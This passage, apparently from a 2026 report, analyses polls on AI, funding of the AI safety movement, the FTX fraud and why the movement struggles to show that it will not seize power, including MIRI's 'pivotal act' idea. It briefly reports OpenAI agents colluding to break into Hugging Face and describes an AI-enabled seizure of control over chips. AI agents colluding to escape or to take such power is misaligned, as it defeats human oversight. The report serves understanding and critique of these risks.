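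No poll published since September 2026 seems to include a question that names effective altruism or AI safety groups. Rethink Priorities had planned a third survey wave for later in 2025, but that timing would also have put it before the dispute.

### What the polls of autumn 2026 asked

Four large polls on AI itself took place in the five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents a survey by the polling company YouGov, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes a poll that the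 network ran with the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS/YouGov, from CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most want to slow AI development down, and very few want to stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Slowing AI development would be a good thing: 55%. A bad thing: 13% |
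| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | AI is developing too quickly: 64%. Too slowly: 8% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, from ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 | AI is bad for society: 57%. Good for society: 42% |

Many people in both parties want AI to develop more slowly. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. This view predates the autumn's arguments. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share of Americans who held it at 63% in February, and a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.

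Forlini suggested in late September that feeling against AI had grown since the administration began its campaign against "doomers". These polls give little support to this claim. The overall share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in February and late September. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but chance could explain a change that small, and their interviews ended within about a week of the "Americanism" post.

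The share of people who fear extinction depends heavily on the question. The *Politico* poll's 63% included everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 38% were very concerned, though, and someone can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. When ABC and its partners asked whether the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction, 33% thought it did (40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans). That is still a large share, given that the president had called the belief a hoax the month before.

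Answers to questions about stopping AI depend just as much on wording. CBS found very few people who wanted to stop it completely. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause and organised the 2023 open letter. A conditional stop is easier to accept than a permanent one, and some who chose "slow down" from Quinnipiac's list might also have supported a pause if it had been the only proposal.

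Some of these opinions are probably weakly held. When Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society, 39% called it negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or gave no answer. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose between good and bad, and a majority chose bad.

### Companies, parties and who should decide

People have much clearer opinions about AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Respondents to the CBS survey tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves, and wanted government to share the job with them.

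Americans do not have much faith in government either. In a 2026 Pew study, summarised in University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In the ABC poll, 49% chose "neither". The gap between the two polls may come partly from the choice of answers, since nearly two in ten AP-NORC respondents said they trusted both parties equally, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About three in ten respondents in both polls approved of Trump's handling of AI.

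Two surveys come close to measuring whom the public would listen to about AI. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, and the companies that develop AI came fourth. A Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee the technology, and 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. The network and the institute have very different politics, but the larger difference is in the choices they offered, because the industry can rank below scientists and still come first against politicians.

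Neither question directly measures whom voters look to for guidance, because a voter may want Congress to write the rules and still listen to someone else about the danger. The preference for scientists could help the movement, which includes many researchers, but it could equally help scientists who think the movement exaggerates. Respondents who ask for "independent scientific organizations" may also not know who funds the ones that study AI risk, and this funding is among the critics' main complaints.

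### Agreeing with a warning without trusting the people who give it

Amodei, Altman and other heads of AI companies had asked for a slower pace shortly before the autumn polls, and many Americans must have agreed with the request while distrusting the executives. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had been following reports of the companies' appeal, and a majority thought slowing down would be a good thing. In the Quinnipiac poll, which came out ten days later, about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. People could just as well agree with the safety movement while distrusting it, or without knowing that it exists.

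People also have many reasons for wanting AI to slow down, and most differ from the movement's. In the ABC poll, extinction was the least feared of the listed risks. Far more people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%) or leave people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the United States. A Minnesota truck driver who wanted more caution told the Associated Press that his main worry was a line of self-driving lorries running up and down the motorway day and night, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

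The second wave of Pulse shows that people do not take sides between the movement and its academic critics. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) asked 2,818 respondents to rate their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. A statement about severe dangers from AI averaged 1.2, and one about algorithmic bias and privacy averaged 1.4. A version that put those present harms ahead of speculative ones still averaged 1.0. The only statement people rejected on average was a call to speed AI up, which averaged −0.3. Those who agreed with one of the worried statements tended to agree with the others, including the two that AI ethics scholars and safety researchers often treat as rivals.

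This kind of agreement requires nothing of the respondent. In the same survey, 56% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all. In the first wave, people rated ten causes, and AI risk came in the bottom half for importance. They rated it slightly below farmed animal welfare as a cause for donors to support. Republicans and Democrats gave it similar ratings, which is unusual and helps anyone who wants a law passed, but these results show little sign that the public wants to give the movement money.

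### Can people distrust a movement they have not heard of?

In 2025, at least 98% of adults could not have said what effective altruism was, so it is hard to argue that the public has turned against the movement. But the public has not come to trust it either. The movement therefore has no public trust to rely on when an official or a newspaper attacks it, and many people will have first heard of it through such an attack.

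Awareness has very probably risen since then. Khaleej Times described effective altruism in November 2026 as newly in the spotlight, and Zachary Robinson told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". If one adult in ten now knows what effective altruism is and half of those dislike it, 50 people in 1,000 would be both informed and hostile, many times the 2025 figure. The published polls neither confirm nor rule out that possibility.

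Richard Ngo's argument about power, which uses Bill Gates as its example, suggests that the movement would be less popular if it were better known. Under the Pulse post, a reader wanted to compare effective altruism with better-known names. Moss replied that he had looked at existing polls and thought Gates was viewed reasonably favourably, though less so than Google. This was a quick remark, and Moss had found no recent figures for the Gates Foundation itself. But it suggests that the conspiracy theories about Gates reflect the views of a loud minority, and that a rich donor can be fairly popular despite having many enemies.

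The public's ignorance is also weak evidence about the groups that have attacked the movement. In the second wave, people with higher incomes were more likely to have heard of effective altruism, and among people who had been to university, those who had attended one of the most selective were the most likely. Rethink Priorities expected young people working in Silicon Valley to be much more likely than others to know the term, partly because of Bankman-Fried. Investors, senior officials and their staff often come from selective universities or Silicon Valley, and a national sample of 5,600 adults includes too few of them to show what they think.

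## Did billionaire funding and the FTX fraud cause distrust?

Since 2022, Dustin Moskovitz's fortune has helped pay for technical advisers in Congress and the federal agencies, so people who work there have had closer contact with the movement's money than most Americans. That arrangement was legal, as were the grants that built most of the field, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud was a crime. Critics often mention the funding and the fraud together, but they would cause distrust in different ways. A private donor who pays for congressional staff bends a norm about how people should gain influence in a democracy, and people can object to that even if the donor is honest. Bankman-Fried's fraud would make people doubt everyone who praised him, because he gave away stolen money.

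### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a charity that trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, and helps them find work in government and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works. They then talk to possible hosts and work full time for a year or two at one that also chooses them. Most fellows received $105,000 a year and a health insurance stipend, and recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below what technology companies offer because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

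Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance, provided almost $3 million for Horizon's first class of fellows in 2022. It also housed the programme until Zwetsloot, who had never run a charity, could set up a separate organisation. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's other donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

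Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government. A senator therefore gets a full-time adviser without paying the salary. The adviser takes instructions from the senator's office, and Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't give its fellows any to promote.

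Founders Pledge's donor recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that the fellowship has had more than 50 fellows and that everyone who finished it stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge considers this a success because very few people with doctorates in AI enter government. The Washington Examiner described a similar pattern as a way for the charity to keep its influence after the fellowship ends.

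### What Politico reported, and how the funders answered

In October 2023, Politico described the Horizon fellowship as part of a network that a billionaire was using to focus Congress on the dangers of future AI. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

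The network also included think tanks that advise Congress. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and in 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND. The network had ties to AI companies too. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board.

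Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy, and that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which its backers might gain. He called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to be "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its own role.

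Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. He denied that money motivated the funders, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic shares to his philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He and Levine pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

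Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and said no particular worldview was required. The document doesn't prove that anyone screened candidates for their beliefs, but it shows why outsiders might suspect it. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows after the initial grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget still came from the foundation.

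Stretton goes too far in describing the fellows as the AI industry's staff, because the companies disagreed even about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". But Stretton's rule applies even if nobody was greedy, because Open Philanthropy had strong opinions about AI policy and was paying people who helped to write it. Moskovitz's promise about his profits removes the personal gain but does not address that objection.

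The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. Politico took many of its facts about placements from Horizon's public website. Yet within days, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), in a Fortune newsletter, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". An email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, is better evidence of concealment. He sent a detailed plan for licensing AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

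In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor on several new groups with links to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had already met with two dozen lawmakers, got its initial funding from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

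Two years later, the Washington Examiner repeated Stretton's remark in support of a different complaint. In 2023 the critics had feared that Horizon's fellows would protect OpenAI and Anthropic. The Examiner focused more on their work on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. The fellowship had hardly changed, but its new critics had other interests at stake. The newspaper pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited some too.

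### How concentrated the money is

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its spending on AI risk since Politico wrote about it. It had spent about $330 million in all the years up to 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed as much as in all of 2025.

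A list of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), allows a rough estimate of the foundation's share. Many of the numbers are guesses from public information, and the list counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own figure, probably because the list includes more kinds of grants.

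| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Other listed funders | about $29 million | about $50 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the total in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Most of its money still came from one couple, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including a little over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

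Funding this concentrated gives a few people great influence over an entire field. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the history of AI safety funding, Campos and Schiff argue that the grants let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many organisations at once. They contrast this elite-led movement with mass movements such as environmentalism. Coefficient Giving has since sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the foundation approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also considers it part of its job to create organisations it thinks should exist, as it did with Horizon. These practices make sense for a funder that believes it has only a few years, but they will look worse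 than the 2023 arrangements to people who already worry about unaccountable donors.

The expected fall to 56% may not reassure the critics either, since much of the new money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger discussed an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Anthropic's executives are expected to favour Coefficient Giving, though Berger said "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, a safety charity that helped to investigate OpenAI's runaway agents in the summer of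 2026, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Later grants might depend on the listings, although this one did not.

### What the fraud at FTX involved

In November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money. He had taken billions of dollars from customers of his exchange, FTX, and deceived its investors and the lenders to his trading firm, Alameda Research.

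Prosecutors had also charged Bankman-Fried with a campaign finance offence, conspiring to make political donations in other people's names. They dropped that charge in July 2023 because the Bahamas, which had extradited him, had not agreed to a trial on it. In December they decided against a second trial, so no jury gave a verdict on the charge. Two of his colleagues, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences. The phrase "campaign finance crimes at FTX" is therefore accurate, but Bankman-Fried was not convicted of one.

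Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and closed when the exchange collapsed that November. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million in grants and investments, only some of it for AI. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange later told a court that the Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million. The largest sum was the roughly $500 million FTX paid for shares in the AI company Anthropic. Even if the Future Fund's entire $132 million had gone to AI safety, it would have been well under half of what Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had spent on AI safety by 2023. Bankman-Fried was an important donor for less than a year, but far more people had heard of him than of Open Philanthropy.

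### Did FTX change what people think?

The second wave of *Pulse*, the American survey from early 2025, has the only figures here that directly link FTX to opinions of effective altruism. Among people who passed the strict test of knowing what effective altruism is, its average rating was 4.4 from those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 from those who had not. Under the looser test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Jamie E and Moss calculated that differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .008 and p = .01).

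The survey can't show that news of the fraud lowered people's opinion by about a point, because respondents answered only once, more than two years after the collapse, and nobody knows what they thought before. Readers of financial and technology news are more likely to know about FTX and to have read other criticism of effective altruism. Some people may also have paid attention to the scandal because they already disliked the movement.

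The test of knowledge is also a problem because mentioning a scandal was enough to pass it, so someone who knew effective altruism only as Bankman-Fried's philosophy could count as well informed. Most of those who felt negative had heard of FTX, under the looser test. But as Jamie E noted in reply to a reader, FTX may have been the main way some of them learned about effective altruism, in which case they would have had no earlier good opinion to lose. It does not follow that people who now like the movement would turn against it if they learned of the fraud.

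The survey also suggests that the damage was limited. About 16% of adults had heard of FTX, but at most 2% could explain effective altruism even loosely, so at least seven in eight of those who had heard of FTX could not have explained the movement its founder supported. Most Americans who remember the fraud probably associate it with cryptocurrency. Awareness of FTX had also fallen by three percentage points since the summer of 2024.

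People close to the movement have a different experience. Khaleej Times reports that effective altruism grew steadily until 2022 and that FTX's collapse badly damaged it. Berger told Smith that the label has "a lot of baggage" and has taken "a lot of reputational hits", though he did not attribute them all to FTX. Daniel Colson, founder of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had once helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at every college, but Matsakis found that by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement. Such distancing may have done further harm, because a journalist who finds the old biographies of members who dropped the label can present the connection as something they were hiding.

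Politicians and journalists also found the scandal useful. In 2023, Politico introduced effective altruism as a movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous. Shyam Sankar and the White House memo both mentioned him in September 2026. That was almost four years after the fraud came to light, and the new attacks began within days of public calls to slow AI down. If FTX had been the main cause of officials' hostility, most of it should have come in 2022 and 2023, when the story was fresh. The scandal more likely gave them an example to use once they had another reason to attack.

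### The funding maps of 2026

That autumn, two publications on the right cited the movement's financial and personal ties as evidence of a conspiracy. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed to have found "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. It went through the summer's events in order, from OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to Dario Amodei's essay in September. For nearly every event, it found someone with a link to effective altruism, such as a grant, a former employer, an account on the Effective Altruism Forum or an old romance.

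Several of the links are real. Coefficient Giving confirms that it funds Redwood and plans to give it more than $70 million over two years. Campos and Schiff support the Stanford Review's account of METR's origins, describing how Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center incubated an organisation to audit AI systems. Other claims are careless. The newspaper wrote that Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. He finances the fund, but he was only one of the institute's founders, and another, the physicist Max Tegmark, has long been its president. The newspaper also wrote that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

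The best evidence of planning is the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, from an account less than a week old, and a lawyer for a campaign group reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Somebody had clearly arranged the publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. This does not show that the rest of the summer's events were planned. They began with an attack by OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI itself brought in METR and Redwood to investigate.

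DataRepublican, a conservative writer who maps the finances of nonprofits, announced a map of the whole effective altruism network. The essay introducing it mentions a charge that AI safety work is "circularly financed". It answers for the movement that effective altruists want to be in charge of both AI development and AI safety, but quotes nobody who holds that view. The essay also reports estimates by Rethink Priorities that compare animals with people. It concedes that the researchers did not mean them as absolute measures of worth, but a few paragraphs later it treats 32 shrimp as equal to one human.

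The essay gives too little attention to the charge of circular finance. In a full circle, an AI company's profits would go to its staff, who would give to a foundation, which would fund the charities that inspect the company. In 2025 about four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's money came from a fortune that Moskovitz had made mainly at Facebook, so the charge was mostly wrong for that year, though his Anthropic shares are a partial exception. If the stock market listings go ahead and Anthropic's employees give as much as Berger hopes, the charge will become much more accurate.

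A map of this field would show dense connections even if nobody had coordinated anything, because most of the money comes from one funder. On the forum's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of AI safety grant money in 2025, so the chance that two dollars picked at random both came from it is about 52% (0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52). Two organisations with several grants each are even more likely to share a funder. The links in these maps are therefore good evidence that funding is concentrated, but very poor evidence of coordination.

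The left has its own version of the charge. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin on 23 November 2026, argues that money the movement says is for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Coefficient Giving's figures give this some support. AI safety, security and training made up about a third of its spending in 2025 and will make up about half in 2026, if the total reaches the $2 billion that Smith reports. But the other half would still be about $1 billion, and the foundation says it is also giving far more to global health and farm animal welfare.

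Jacobin also reported that Manifund, a small funding platform, had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. Manifund gave away only about 1% of the money on the forum's list in 2025, but the hire caused an uproar and gave critics a new reason to talk about FTX four years after its collapse.

### Do rival donors meet the same suspicion?

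If billionaire money caused the distrust, critics should also distrust donors on other sides of the argument. Some critics apply the same standard to everyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following the "same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had built his own network in Washington. Stretton's rule about fellows would apply to any sponsor with an interest in policy. Lazzaro compared the fellowship with the nearly $69 million that five technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022, and disliked both. For these critics, the way the movement gained influence does seem to be a real cause of distrust.

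Others are more selective about which donors they scrutinise. In 2023 Politico presented a group of civil rights and consumer organisations as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network, without examining who funded them. In 2026 the officials and investors who complained about Moskovitz's money said much less about the AI industry's own political committees. Meanwhile, Democrats in Congress were investigating Nvidia's contributions to Trump's projects, and the Treasury was reportedly preparing to review George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Each party mostly investigates the other side's donors. Moskovitz has given large sums to Democrats, which would make many Republicans suspicious of him even if he had never taken an interest in AI.

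There is also an old, nonpartisan argument against big philanthropy. In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argued that large foundations turn private wealth into public power, with help from the tax system and little accountability. He also thought foundations could be justified if they funded long-term experiments that markets and governments neglect. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July 2026 event at which Reich and Berger debated the new AI fortunes. Berger defended philanthropy on similar grounds, telling Smith that it should support causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority or market behind them. This is a good argument for funding research on how to control AI systems, which few others would have funded ten years ago, but a weaker one for funding salaries in Congress, where voters are supposed to decide what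 gets attention.

Reich's argument is about how citizens should view rich donors, and Pulse did not ask people for their opinions of them. A pollster could find out by giving several groups the same description of the Horizon fellowship but naming a different sponsor to each, such as Moskovitz, a chipmaker or a scientific society. If people disapproved of every sponsor except the scientific society, that would suggest they object to rich donors and companies paying for government staff. If Republicans objected mainly to Moskovitz and Democrats mainly to the chipmaker, party loyalty would be the better explanation.

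## Why is it hard for the movement to show that it will not take power?

Even if critics knew every donor, they would not know what the AI safety movement would do if it controlled a very powerful AI. Members can say they don't want to rule, and most of them probably mean it, but people who did want control would say the same thing. Sincere members may also change their minds once they have power.

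### Why a promise of restraint persuades hardly anyone

Imagine an observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a group is hungry for power and an 80% chance that it is benign. The group promises never to take control of AI. Perhaps 99% of benign groups would make that promise, but so would 95% of power-hungry ones, because the words are free and silence would look bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, multiplies the observer's odds by the ratio of these two rates:

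20/80 × 95/99 ≈ 0.24

Odds of 0.24 to 1 are a probability of about 19%, so the promise has lowered the observer's suspicion by less than one percentage point.

Now suppose the government offers the group control of a new agency that decides which AI models companies may release, and the group turns it down. If 60% of benign groups would refuse and only 5% of power-hungry ones would, the calculation changes:

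20/80 × 5/60 ≈ 0.02

Suspicion falls to about 2%, because a power-hungry group that refused power would be giving up what it wants. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used similar reasoning to show how employers could learn something about applicants from a degree, even if the applicants had learned nothing while earning it, provided that less able people found it harder to get.

If the group had accepted the post, the observer's suspicion would have risen to 37%, even though 40% of benign groups would also have accepted. This is a problem for a movement whose members believe they could use such a post to prevent a catastrophe, because they can reassure people about their motives only by giving up influence they sincerely think they need.

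Some sacrifices do not show whether a group would take power. Dustin Moskovitz has promised his Anthropic profits to his philanthropy, which means giving up the money, but he can still gain influence by giving it away through a foundation.

### A sincere group can change its mind

The political scientist James Fearon described the second difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there is usually a peaceful deal that both would prefer, and Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength.

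In a simple example, two states share land that yields 10 units of income a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining income and each side loses 5 units to the war. This year each state has an even chance of winning, but from next year one of them, the rising state, would have an 80% chance.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 to each state. Both know that an even split for ten years would be better, since it would give each of them 50. Next year, though, the rising state could expect 0.8 × 90 − 5 = 67 from a war, but only 45 from an even split over the remaining nine years. It will therefore demand at least 67, which leaves its neighbour no more than 23. Even if the rising state hands over all 10 units this year, the neighbour gets at most 33 in total, so it does better by attacking now for an expected 45.

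An investor who expects safety advocates to gain power over his company has a similar reason to attack them early, while they are weak. This might help explain why such a small movement has such determined enemies. Nobody has shown that the critics reason this way, and the analogy is loose because a company that loses a political fight can usually try again after the next election.

The commitment problem also undoes much of what a costly signal achieves. Suppose that refusing the agency has reduced the chance that the group has bad motives to 2%, but a benign group has a 20% chance of changing its mind once it holds power. The total risk is then 2% + 98% × 20%, or about 22%. In later work, Fearon distinguished signals that sink costs from signals that tie hands. Turning down an office sinks a cost but leaves the group free to accept the next offer. To tie its hands, the group would have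 to ensure that it would lose a great deal by changing its mind later, or that it couldn't.

OpenAI's founders disagreed over whether to trust a promise to give up power. Sam Altman testified that Elon Musk had wanted "total control" of any for-profit arm at the start and had promised to reduce it over time (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Altman did not believe him, because years of working with start-ups had taught him that leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. When the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said he might pass it to his children. Altman's account of Musk's intentions is partisan, because he was defending himself in a lawsuit that Musk had brought and both men had wanted to be chief executive. But his reason for refusing Musk control would apply to anyone, including Altman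 himself.

### The pivotal act

Critics who say the movement would take power can point to the "pivotal act" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, used to hope for. MIRI had in mind a drastic use of AI to stop all dangerous rivals. The online encyclopedia Arbital defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. An earlier definition on the same page also included disasters, such as AI destroying humanity. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

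The wiki entry *Pivotal act* describes Yudkowsky's best-known example, in which a team builds self-replicating nanomachines and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He meant it as an illustration of how strong the act would have to be, not as a plan. He reasoned that several teams would learn to build dangerous AI at about the same time, and that one careless team would be enough to kill everyone. A careful team that got there first would therefore have to stop the others. He thought it should use an AI limited to one task, because such a system would be easier to make safe than one that ran the world.

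The aim was to gain time, but the act would require almost total power. Yudkowsky wrote that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness", as the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A team that could destroy chips in every country, even if every army opposed it, could do nearly anything else to those countries too. Any court or government that could restrain the team could also prevent the act. The team would need to keep its power after the act, because manufacturers could build new chips and it would have to keep watching them. Everyone else would have only the team's promise that it would use the machines for nothing else.

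Critch objected that a laboratory known to be planning such an act would create a lot of fear, and that humanity should not encourage anyone to act alone. He preferred outcomes that many institutions reach together. Another sympathetic critic warned that the idea encourages a race, because each developer would worry that a rival might burn its chips first. The same critic complained that the idea made the safety community look like supervillains.

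Other people in the field tried to find a promise that would calm such fears. *Suppose that we do live in a hard-takeoff singleton world, what then?* proposes that a project which might gain decisive power should commit to never making anyone regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. A reader noticed that this still allowed the project to punish people who had not helped, and the author agreed to rule out threats as well. But nobody could enforce even the improved promise once the project had decisive power.

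MIRI no longer counts on a careful team to save the world. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called for an international ban on building superintelligence. That year, MIRI's governance researchers also drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and monitors large clusters of chips. Force would remain part of the arrangement, since Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. But the force would belong to governments acting under a treaty, rather than to a private team that answers to nobody.

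Press accounts of Shyam Sankar's essay and of the White House memo mention Bankman-Fried but not pivotal acts. The idea of a pivotal act has probably done more harm among people who follow the field closely than among officials.

### Companies that worried people founded

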